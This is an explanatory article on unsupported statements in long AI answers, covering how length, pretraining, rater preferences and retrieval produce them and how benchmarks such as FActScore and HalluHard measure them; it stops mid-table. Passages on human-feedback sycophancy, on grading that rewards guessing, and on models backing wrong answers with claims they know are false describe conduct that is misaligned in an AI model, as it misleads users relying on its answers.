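# Unsupported statements in long AI answers: the risks to users and the methods for reducing them

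## What counts as an unsupported statement in a long answer

An unsupported statement in an AI answer is one that the system's source does not back. The source may be a document the user supplied, a web page the system fetched, or a work the answer cites. The problem matters most in long answers, where a search engine or chat assistant writes several paragraphs in reply to a question about an illness, a share price or a point of law. Many of the statements in such an answer are sound, and the unsupported ones have the same tone and grammar, so readers seldom notice them.

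Researchers and journalists usually call the problem hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". These are two different faults. A statement can have both, but an unsupported statement is sometimes true.

### How a language model writes an answer

These systems run on large language models, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training sets a model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, which the model uses to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A procedure called decoding picks one, and the system adds it to the text and repeats the process. Given the words "The Forth Bridge opened in", a good model gives a high probability to the tokens that spell 1890, the correct year, and a low but nonzero probability to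 those that spell 1894. A 500-word answer takes six or seven hundred of these steps, none of which includes a separate check that the sentence being written is true.

In the simplest arrangement, a model writes its answer from its parameters alone. The parameters retain traces of an enormous body of training text, but people can seldom identify the passage behind a given sentence. The answer may well be right, but it comes with no document to check it against.

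Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step before the model writes. A component called the retriever uses the user's question to fetch passages from the web or a fixed collection, and the system places them in the model's input beside the question. The model then writes token by token as before. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as A = M(q, R), where A is the answer, M the model, q the question and R the retrieved references. Retrieval provides text to check the answer against, but the answer can still go beyond that text because the model's parameters influence every token.

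One answer in *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the parameters. The study put 230 real financial requests to 18 AI systems and recorded what each one looked up, though the records for two systems were only partial. One request was about an Australian property group whose fees dry up when the cost of capital is high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explained in passing that the cost of capital includes both the interest that lenders charge and the return that shareholders demand. This explanation is correct, but none of the material the system had retrieved contained it.

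### Where people meet long answers

Search summaries have the largest audience. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary results whether or not the user wants one, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in the spring of 2026. Overviews appeared for 65% of the searches phrased as questions and under 10% of the rest. Overviews are a retrieval product. A version of Google's Gemini model writes each one from web pages and links to them, with a median of eight pages per overview.

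Chat assistants differ in that users open them on purpose and they search only some of the time. Within one conversation, a reply based on web pages may be followed by one based only on the model's parameters. Alphabet's chief executive said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

Research agents write long reports. In *AgenticFinBench*, the average number of separate factual claims per answer ranged from 28 to 127 across the 18 systems. A program called a harness gives the model tools for searching, reading pages and calculating, which the model can call repeatedly before it writes the final text. However, models don't always use these tools, and one pairing of model and harness produced more than half of its answers without any recorded tool calls.

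Professional tools search narrower collections. Legal assistants retrieve from statutes and judgments, and clinical tools from treatment guidelines and journal articles. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight legal systems that drew on the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code. The systems' answers were shorter, averaging 4 to 18 claims, but a lawyer may act on any one of those claims.

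What counts as the source depends on the kind of system. For a search summary, it is the linked pages. For a research agent, it is the trace, meaning everything the agent's tools returned. *AgenticFinBench* accepts calculations on figures in the trace as evidence, but not the model's own reasoning. A chat assistant that answers without searching has no source in this sense, unless the answer cites one or the user supplied one. Without a source, a reader can only check whether the claims are true.

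### Supported is not the same as factual

A claim is the smallest factual statement that someone can check by itself. "Brunel designed the bridge, which opened in 1894" holds two. Suppose that a system retrieves this two-sentence source, invented for the purpose:

*The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. It opened in March 1890.*

Asked about the bridge, the system writes an answer with five claims.

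| Claim in the answer | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth. | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1894. | No, the source contradicts it | No |
| UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2015. | No, the source does not mention it | Yes |
| Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it. | No, the source does not mention it | No, John Fowler and Benjamin Baker did |
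| Building began in 1882, according to Ada Pellworth's book *Cantilevers in Winter*. | No, the source does not mention it | The date is right, but there is no such book |

The source does not support four of the five claims, though the UNESCO claim and the date in the last claim are correct.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express this distinction in symbols. Let R be the reference text and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts it. A reference can fail to support a claim (R ⊭ c) without contradicting it. For example, the source above does not contradict the Brunel claim, because it contains nothing about a designer.

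- **Faithfulness:** the answer fails if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- **Factual correctness:** the answer fails if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

The two tests give matching results for an answer that gives only the correct core, for one that adds a false detail to it, and for one that gets the core wrong. Their results differ when an answer adds something true to the correct core. For example, an answer with only the train claim and the UNESCO claim fails the first test and passes the second.

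The right test depends on the task. If a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's file, a true statement from outside the file is still a fault, because the doctor will assume it came from the file. But if someone asks an open question and the reference is a two-word answer key, it makes little sense to mark down every true elaboration. Valjakka and colleagues criticize faithfulness labels only for open questions of this kind.

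A statement can also be supported but false, because its source can be wrong. When asked about a chapter of Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*, one system in *AgenticFinBench* reported that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. The figure came from someone's reading notes, which the system had retrieved. The book gives the historical average as about 2.5% and uses 3% as an assumption about the future, but comparing the answer with the notes could not have exposed the error.

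Citations can also fail in two ways. The Pellworth book is a reference failure, which means the cited work does not exist or the citation gets its details wrong. In the interviews behind *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), one scholar caught a wrong detail in the citation of a real work only because it was in the scholar's own name. A content failure, where the cited work is real but does not support the statement, is harder to spot. If the answer above had linked its UNESCO sentence to the two-sentence source, the link would have led to a page about the right bridge, but that page does not mention UNESCO.

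Support comes in degrees as well. Xu and colleagues sort claims under five labels. A source may fully support a claim, or support it only in vaguer terms. Two sources may conflict, as when one dates a film to 2023 and another to 2024. A source may contradict the claim, as when an overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon but the cited pages described a loop around it without entering orbit. Or the cited pages may not address the claim at all. It can be just as hard to determine whether a claim is true. The *AgenticFinBench* auditors could neither confirm nor refute one system's range for property yields, so they left it as unverified.

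The number of hallucinations counted in an answer depends on these choices, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition. Das and colleagues report a broad rate, which counts every claim that the evidence fails to support, and a strict rate, which counts only contradictions. The Forth Bridge answer has four hallucinations by the broad count and one by the strict count. *AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as a hallucination only if it both lacks support in the trace and conflicts with outside evidence. The answer has two under that definition, the opening date and the claim about Brunel, and a third if an auditor treats a failed search for the Pellworth book as a refutation.

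### What length does to the odds

Suppose that each claim in an answer is unsupported with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a given claim is supported is 1 − p, and the chance that all n claims are supported is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

P(every claim supported) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in Google's overviews, so 0.11 is a realistic value for p. At that rate, an answer with one claim has an 89% chance of being wholly supported. The chance falls to 56% for five claims, about 31% for ten, and 22% for 13, the average number in the overviews studied. For 50 claims, an ordinary number for a research agent's answer, it is 0.3%.

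Under the same formula, 90% of ten-claim answers will be free of unsupported claims only if p, the chance that any one claim is unsupported, falls to about 1%. For 50-claim answers, p has to fall to about 0.2%.

Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect of length. If 11% of claims are unsupported and each answer contains ten claims, the average is 1.1 unsupported claims per answer. If these were spread evenly, every answer would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in as few answers as possible, 11% of answers would be entirely unsupported and 89% would have no unsupported claims. If errors were independent, 31% of answers would have none. In actual systems, errors are somewhat more concentrated than independence would predict. In every system in *AgenticFinBench*, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for between 38% and 93% of the claims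 that auditors could not confirm. One of the systems, Kimi K3, averaged 73 claims per answer, of which about 4% were unconfirmed. If those errors were independent, roughly 96% of answers of that length would contain at least one unconfirmed claim, but the auditors found one in 61%.

Longer answers are still more likely to contain an unconfirmed claim. When the auditors grouped Kimi K3's answers by number of claims, the share with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the quarter with the fewest claims to 81% in the quarter with the most, while the rate per claim barely changed. In some settings the rate per claim also gets worse with length. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of correct facts in biographies written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500.

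### Why one verdict does not fit

Judging a whole long answer as right or wrong requires a definition of "wrong". Under the strictest rule, an answer is wrong if it contains even one unsupported claim. Two of the legal AI systems that Das and colleagues tested score the same under this rule, with at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of each system's GDPR answers. But one system made about 18 claims per answer, with 1.5% of its claims unsupported, while the other made about 7, with 3.0% unsupported. The rule doesn't reflect this twofold difference in error rate, and it penalises the system that told the user more.

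A lenient rule, which passes an answer that is mostly right, is worse for anyone about to act on that answer. When asked to analyse the toy company Pop Mart, Kimi K3 reported that the shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, but the data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%. This is only one claim in a long report, but it is probably one that an investor would look at first.

The parts of an answer differ in kind as well as in importance. *DECK* (2026), a classification of model errors, gives the example of a biography that can repeat a common misconception in one sentence and give made-up dates in another. A method that catches one of these errors may miss the other. Some sentences make no factual claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's overviews on medical questions, split 3,474 overviews into 24,060 statements. About 18% were headings or conversational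 filler, and another 21% were factual but had no citation, so they couldn't be checked against a cited page.

Researchers therefore tend to judge long answers claim by claim and report precision, the share of stated claims that are right. Precision is also incomplete, because it ignores facts that the answer leaves out. If the Forth Bridge answer were cut to its first sentence, its precision would be perfect, but it wouldn't tell a reader when the bridge opened. Recall measures the share of needed facts that the answer states, and a system can usually raise its precision by accepting lower recall.

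## How unsupported statements get into an answer

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and answer questions helpfully. Both stages can lead to unsupported claims, and writing a long answer adds more.

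### What pretraining makes likely

False training text can cause false answers, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model should make errors even if all of its training text is correct. They did this by showing that the model's error rate when it writes statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

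The classification test starts with all the plausible texts of some kind, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Half of the test examples are valid texts drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the other half are random picks from E. The base model itself acts as the classifier. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, state the result as follows:

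err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and err_iiv is the share of test examples that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more possible errors than valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's own output that scores above the threshold and the share of training text that does.

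The formula follows from the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If it accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it more often than a random draw from E would. If it rejects valid texts, the model gives some of the training text a probability of 1/|E| or less, and a calibrated model must put about the same share of its own output in that range. Only a little of that share can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. The formula has a factor of 2 because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test.

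The formula can be applied to birthdays. Suppose that the training text never gives a certain person's birthday and that the model must name a date. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. The model has no information to choose between them, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

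Some birthdays appear in training text many times, some once and some never. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) linked errors to the facts that appear exactly once. They used an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations that occur only once as the approximate chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the names of capital cities wrong, because training text repeats them so often.

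The 2025 proof extends this result to models that respond to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". It also subtracts small corrections, which come to about one percentage point for birthdays and a billion training examples. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learning procedure whose error rate is at most about the share of facts seen once, so the theory can't establish a much higher minimum rate for facts of this kind.

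The 20% figure assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The proof also assumes that the training text is error-free, and the errors in real text should increase the model's errors. Finally, δ has to be small. Pretraining tends to ensure this, because if the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions.

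Models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model rather than missing facts, because the model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### What the bound does not show

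The bound applies to base models, and a model that abstains can avoid it. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never make an error. Its output would be very different from its training text, so δ would be large and the formula would no longer imply that it must make errors. Post-training can move a model some way in this direction. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, written for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, although accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

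Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for every model. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the true answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong at least once, but the argument doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about ordinary facts. They also count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid one, and much of the dispute over inevitability results from this difference.

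The bound is less informative about long answers because it counts a biography with one false claim as an error, just like a biography with ten. It also does not explain invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear many times in training text, in other works' references, library indexes and their authors' pages, so there is no statistical need for a model to make up a title. They suggest limited capacity as one possible reason, since a model's parameters have to store much more than titles.

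### Familiar names and the default refusal

Post-training teaches chat models to decline some questions that they can't answer, which requires an internal signal of which questions those are. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that were active almost exclusively on known names or on unknown ones. One feature responded to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine".

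When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest Gemma chat model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model decline slightly less often and invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

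Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, declines to answer by default. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and apologises when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information on. If researchers artificially activate the familiar-name features, the model picks a sport for Batkin more or less at random. The researchers had to activate these features much more strongly than normal, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

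The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but can't recall the particular fact it needs. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some features that respond to familiar names were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them, the model declined to answer. Long answers probably make this failure more likely. If a user asks for the biography of a moderately famous person, the model will recognise the name even if it can't recall the schools, dates and prizes that a biography usually includes.

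### What raters reward

Much of post-training relies on human judgement. Raters compare answers to the same question, a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce such answers. This rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters can detect it. Suppose one biography gives a date of birth, a school and a first employer, while another gives only the employer and marks the rest as uncertain. A rater who has only two minutes will probably prefer the fuller biography because it appears better informed, even though checking every detail may show that the school is wrong.

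Raters also tend to like agreement. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, training on human feedback induces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users. A user who asks why Brunel chose a cantilever design for the Forth Bridge may therefore get a list of reasons instead of being told that Brunel didn't design it.

Automatic grading can have a similar bias. WildBench, a test built from real user requests, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues concluded that, under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains made-up facts. Most other benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, which rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same proof, Vempala argued that this kind of post-training destroys the base model's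 calibration.

Training on human feedback has reduced some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters can often recognise without looking anything up. Raters are much less likely to notice a wrong year in the career of a minor judge, so this training probably does less to remove errors of that kind.

### Longer answers and scarcer facts

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by changing only the number of words they asked for. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, at five lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each answer into separate facts and compared them with Wikipedia, then ran a Google search for any that Wikipedia didn't support. On a sample of 786 facts, the checker agreed with human annotators 89% of the time.

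More than half of the four-point fall in the biographies' precision came between 100 and 200 words. In the other descriptions, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Although these changes in precision are small, the share of wrong facts rose by roughly two-thirds in both cases. The checker may account for some of the increase. Longer answers contain more obscure facts, and a single search is more likely to miss the evidence for an obscure fact even when it is true.

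The researchers then looked for the cause and found that a longer preceding text made almost no difference. When GPT-4o wrote 200 words about a person's career, precision stayed close to 92.5% whether the preceding section on early life ran to 100 words or about 400. Precision depended instead on how much the model had to write about one subject. In another test, GPT-4o wrote either 400 words about one part of a person's life or 400 words divided equally between two parts. Both conditions covered the same parts and the same total number of words.

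| Parts of the life covered | Precision with 400 words on each | Precision with 200 words on each |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

A model asked for a short answer can limit itself to facts it recalls reliably, but a request for more detail forces it to use less certain ones. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion. When GPT-4o wrote 100 words on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, it said he served as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. When it wrote 200 words, it described his promotion to the post and wrongly dated it to 2009.

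The pretraining bound would suggest this pattern. Many texts mention a judge's highest post, but perhaps only one gives the year of an earlier appointment, so a longer biography draws more heavily on facts that appear once or not at all in the training data. The experiment tested only GPT-4o, which had to write from its parameters. In *AgenticFinBench*, where systems could search, Kimi K3's rate of unconfirmed claims barely changed with answer length. It may have looked up new facts as the answer grew, although that study didn't control answer length.

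### Errors that lead to more errors

A model writes each token based on all the text before it, including its own mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before giving any reasoning, and GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly.

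After giving a wrong answer, GPT-4 and ChatGPT justified it with more false claims. GPT-4 stated that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9685. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT recognised 67%. So the models often made claims they could recognise as false, to fit an answer they had already given.

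These models are old, and the questions were designed to catch a system that answers before working anything out. Telling the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and greatly reduced them on the others. Current reasoning models work step by step by default, but in any long answer, later statements still have to fit earlier ones.

It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary factual writing. Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision fell by only half a percentage point in the next sentence, and across all later sentences it was slightly higher than before. In the unaltered biographies, an unsupported fact was slightly more likely to be followed immediately by another, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the correlation disappeared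 after that.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a stronger link between consecutive unsupported claims in 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. About 29% of that model's claims were unsupported after a supported claim, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

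Unsupported claims also became more common towards the end of an answer. On one set of long factual questions, the share of claims that were unsupported rose from about 11% to about 28% for the largest Qwen3 model, an increase of 153%, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest. The largest model was still much more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest was at the beginning, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is true only of how much accuracy declines within an answer.

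Errors that occur together don't necessarily cause one another. A model that can't recall where someone went to school may also be unable to recall what they studied there, and both claims will be wrong for the same reason. Chakrabarti partly allows for this by comparing claims within answers that contain both supported and unsupported ones, but some passages of an answer are still harder than others. He also adjusted the models' token choices using a stronger model's probabilities, which cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Because the adjustment adds information from the stronger model, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from preventing earlier errors from causing later ones.

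The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if the subject of an early error affects whether it leads to more errors. A false birth date gives a model little to build on in later sentences. But if the model wrongly claims that a prime number isn't prime, it needs a factorisation to support the claim, and that factorisation must also be false. In the Forth Bridge answer, the wrong opening date could occur without leading to further errors, but a model that has named Brunel as the designer may go on to compare the bridge with his other works.

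A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to these later errors. At the start of the first unsupported claim, the probabilities for the next token spread out over more options. In the Qwen3 models, this spread halved within a single token, while the gap between the model's probabilities and the stronger model's took three to five tokens to halve. Once the model has written a wrong name, the next few words are easy to predict. A detector that uses only the model's own uncertainty is therefore more likely to catch the first error than the ones that follow.

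### Errors that survive retrieval

Models go beyond the documents they are given, even when told to use only those documents. Retrieval should in principle remove much of the problem, because the model no longer has to recall every fact. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must go beyond a document it is given, since a system could check each statement against the document and delete those that fail. In the flight questions, the prompt listed all twelve available flights, but GPT-4 still proposed a route with a flight from city K to city G, which wasn't on the list. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that there was no such flight.

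Sometimes the model never receives the evidence it needs. Its input can hold only a limited amount of text, so the retriever ranks the passages it finds and discards those that don't fit. Mohsin and colleagues describe errors in this ranking as a basic weakness of retrieval. Fetching more passages only partly helps, because the extra ones tend to be less relevant. If the right passage is missing, the model can either guess or state that it doesn't have the answer, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still favours guessing.

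A model can also wrongly combine details from sources that are each correct. Suppose a search for the Forth Bridge returns one page about it and another about the nearby Forth Road Bridge, which opened in 1964. The model might write that the Forth Bridge carries trains and opened in 1964. Both details come from the retrieved pages, but neither page supports the whole sentence. A reader who follows a link to the road bridge's page will find the year 1964 and may stop checking.

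Often the retrieved pages answer only part of the question, and the model fills the gap from its parameters. Mohsin and colleagues describe a weak coupling between retrieved and generated text, meaning that the retrieved passages influence what the model writes but do not limit it. GPT-6 Astra added its explanation of the cost of capital in this way, and the explanation was correct. The claims about UNESCO and Brunel in the Forth Bridge answer could also have come from the model's parameters.

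## How support is measured, and what audits of deployed systems found

To count the unsupported claims in a long answer, researchers split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, decide whether the evidence supports it, and combine the verdicts into a score. Choices at any of these steps can greatly change the score. OpenAI's GPT-5 has an error rate of about 1% on one test of long answers and 72% on another. Two audits of Google's AI Overviews in early 2026 found that 11% and 33% of claims were unsupported.

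### Splitting an answer and checking the pieces

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the procedure using biographies of 183 people written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity. Only Perplexity searched the web. Annotators split each biography into claims, or "atomic facts", and a second group checked every fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

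Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version. A language model splits the text into individual facts, and a judge model checks whether passages retrieved from Wikipedia support each one. The automatic scores differed from the human scores by less than 2%, but this figure compares only totals, and a judge that wrongly rejects ten facts and wrongly accepts ten others still gets the total right.

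Wikipedia doesn't cover everything, so in 2024 Wei and colleagues replaced it with Google Search in a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). As *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, writes a search query for it, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. This works well for facts that appear in encyclopedias. But the search tool returns only snippets of each page, so SAFE can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down, or accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous.

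Splitting answers into claims also introduces errors. Xu and colleagues used the model Grok 4.1 Fast to extract claims from Google's overviews, and two annotators checked the results for 100 overviews. They found that 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, half of them because they made no sense outside their original sentence. But the model had missed 273 facts, about a sixth of the total. An unsupported rate excludes facts the extractor misses, which may be better or worse supported than the rest.

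### Turning verdicts into a score

FActScore is a measure of precision. For one answer, the formula is:

precision = S / N

An answer's precision is S/N, where S is the number of supported facts and N is the number of all facts in the answer. A model's score is the average precision of its answers. Min and colleagues say this score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The last assumption understates serious errors. It would give Kimi K3's error about the direction of Pop Mart's share price the same weight as a wrong detail about a shop opening.

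InstructGPT scored 42.5% on FActScore, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. These systems are now outdated, but their scores still illustrate the effect of excluding refusals, as FActScore does. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies. If each refusal had counted as zero, ChatGPT would have scored 50.0% and InstructGPT, which almost never declined, 42.3%. ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would have been about half as large.

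Not every statement the study labeled "unsupported" was false. The researchers examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. Seven more were mostly things that would be expected to appear in Wikipedia if they were true, such as an actress's appearance in a particular film. Three were the annotators' mistakes.

The formula also favours short answers, such as the Forth Bridge answer cut to its first sentence. Researchers would like to add a measure of recall, but *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer ought to contain. The usual substitute, which *VERISCORE* (2024) credits to SAFE, only asks whether the answer contains enough supported facts:

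recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

K is the number of supported facts that earns full marks for recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. An answer with no supported facts scores zero. The choice of K can reverse the ranking of two answers, as an invented example shows.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 40 | F1 at K = 40 | F1 at K = 5 |
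|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all supported | 100% | 12.5% | 22% | 100% |
| 50 claims, 45 supported | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

*VERISCORE* sets K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. Adding a wordier model to the comparison can therefore lower another model's score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that the median is a poor guide to the most claims an answer could be expected to contain. It calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead of recall. Neither measure shows whether the answer contains the facts the reader needed. If a reader asked when the Forth Bridge opened, an answer with forty supported facts about its rivets would get full recall at K = 40, even if it left out the date.

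### HalluHard: harder questions and a judge that reads the source

By 2025 the best models scored close to the maximum on some of the older tests. With web search, GPT-5 correctly answered 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in which about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong. Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 as a harder replacement, closer to how people use chat assistants.

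HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI legal research tools published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. Half of the research questions are about papers with at most 30 citations, which training text is unlikely to cover in detail. After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

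To keep costs down, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three non-programming fields and drew five claims at random from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. They argue that a fixed sample also makes it harder for a model to gain by writing less. It does stop long answers from dominating the total, but a model could still gain by writing short, cautious answers, because the five claims drawn from them would also be cautious.

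The judge model plans up to five rounds of searches for each claim and opens the pages and PDFs it finds. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and judges the reference and the content separately. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails on either. Partial support counts as a failure, and the judge once rejected a reference for giving a paper's pages as 637–644 when the paper ends on page 645.

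Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to the research questions. The researchers compared three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
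| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

Reading the full text of sources helped HalluHard's judge. In half of the cases where the judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little of the source's text. For example, one claim was about how certain hypothetical particles affect a rare decay. The review article it cited discusses this effect, but the search snippets described the article only in general terms. Most other disagreements were about how closely a claim has to follow the source's wording, which the students also disagreed about. On legal claims, a human checker agreed with the judge's content verdict 86% of the time.

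Errors of this size matter more when the true rate is low. Suppose a judge misclassifies 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones. A true unsupported rate of 60% would then appear as about 58%, a rate of 30% as about 35%, and a rate of 1% as about 13%. In the last case, nearly all of the flagged claims would be supported. HalluHard's judge is accurate enough to distinguish a model with mostly unsupported claims from one with a third unsupported, but it couldn't confirm that a model made almost no unsupported claims.

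### What HalluHard found

Without web search, the average rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The researchers tested two leading models both with and without search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
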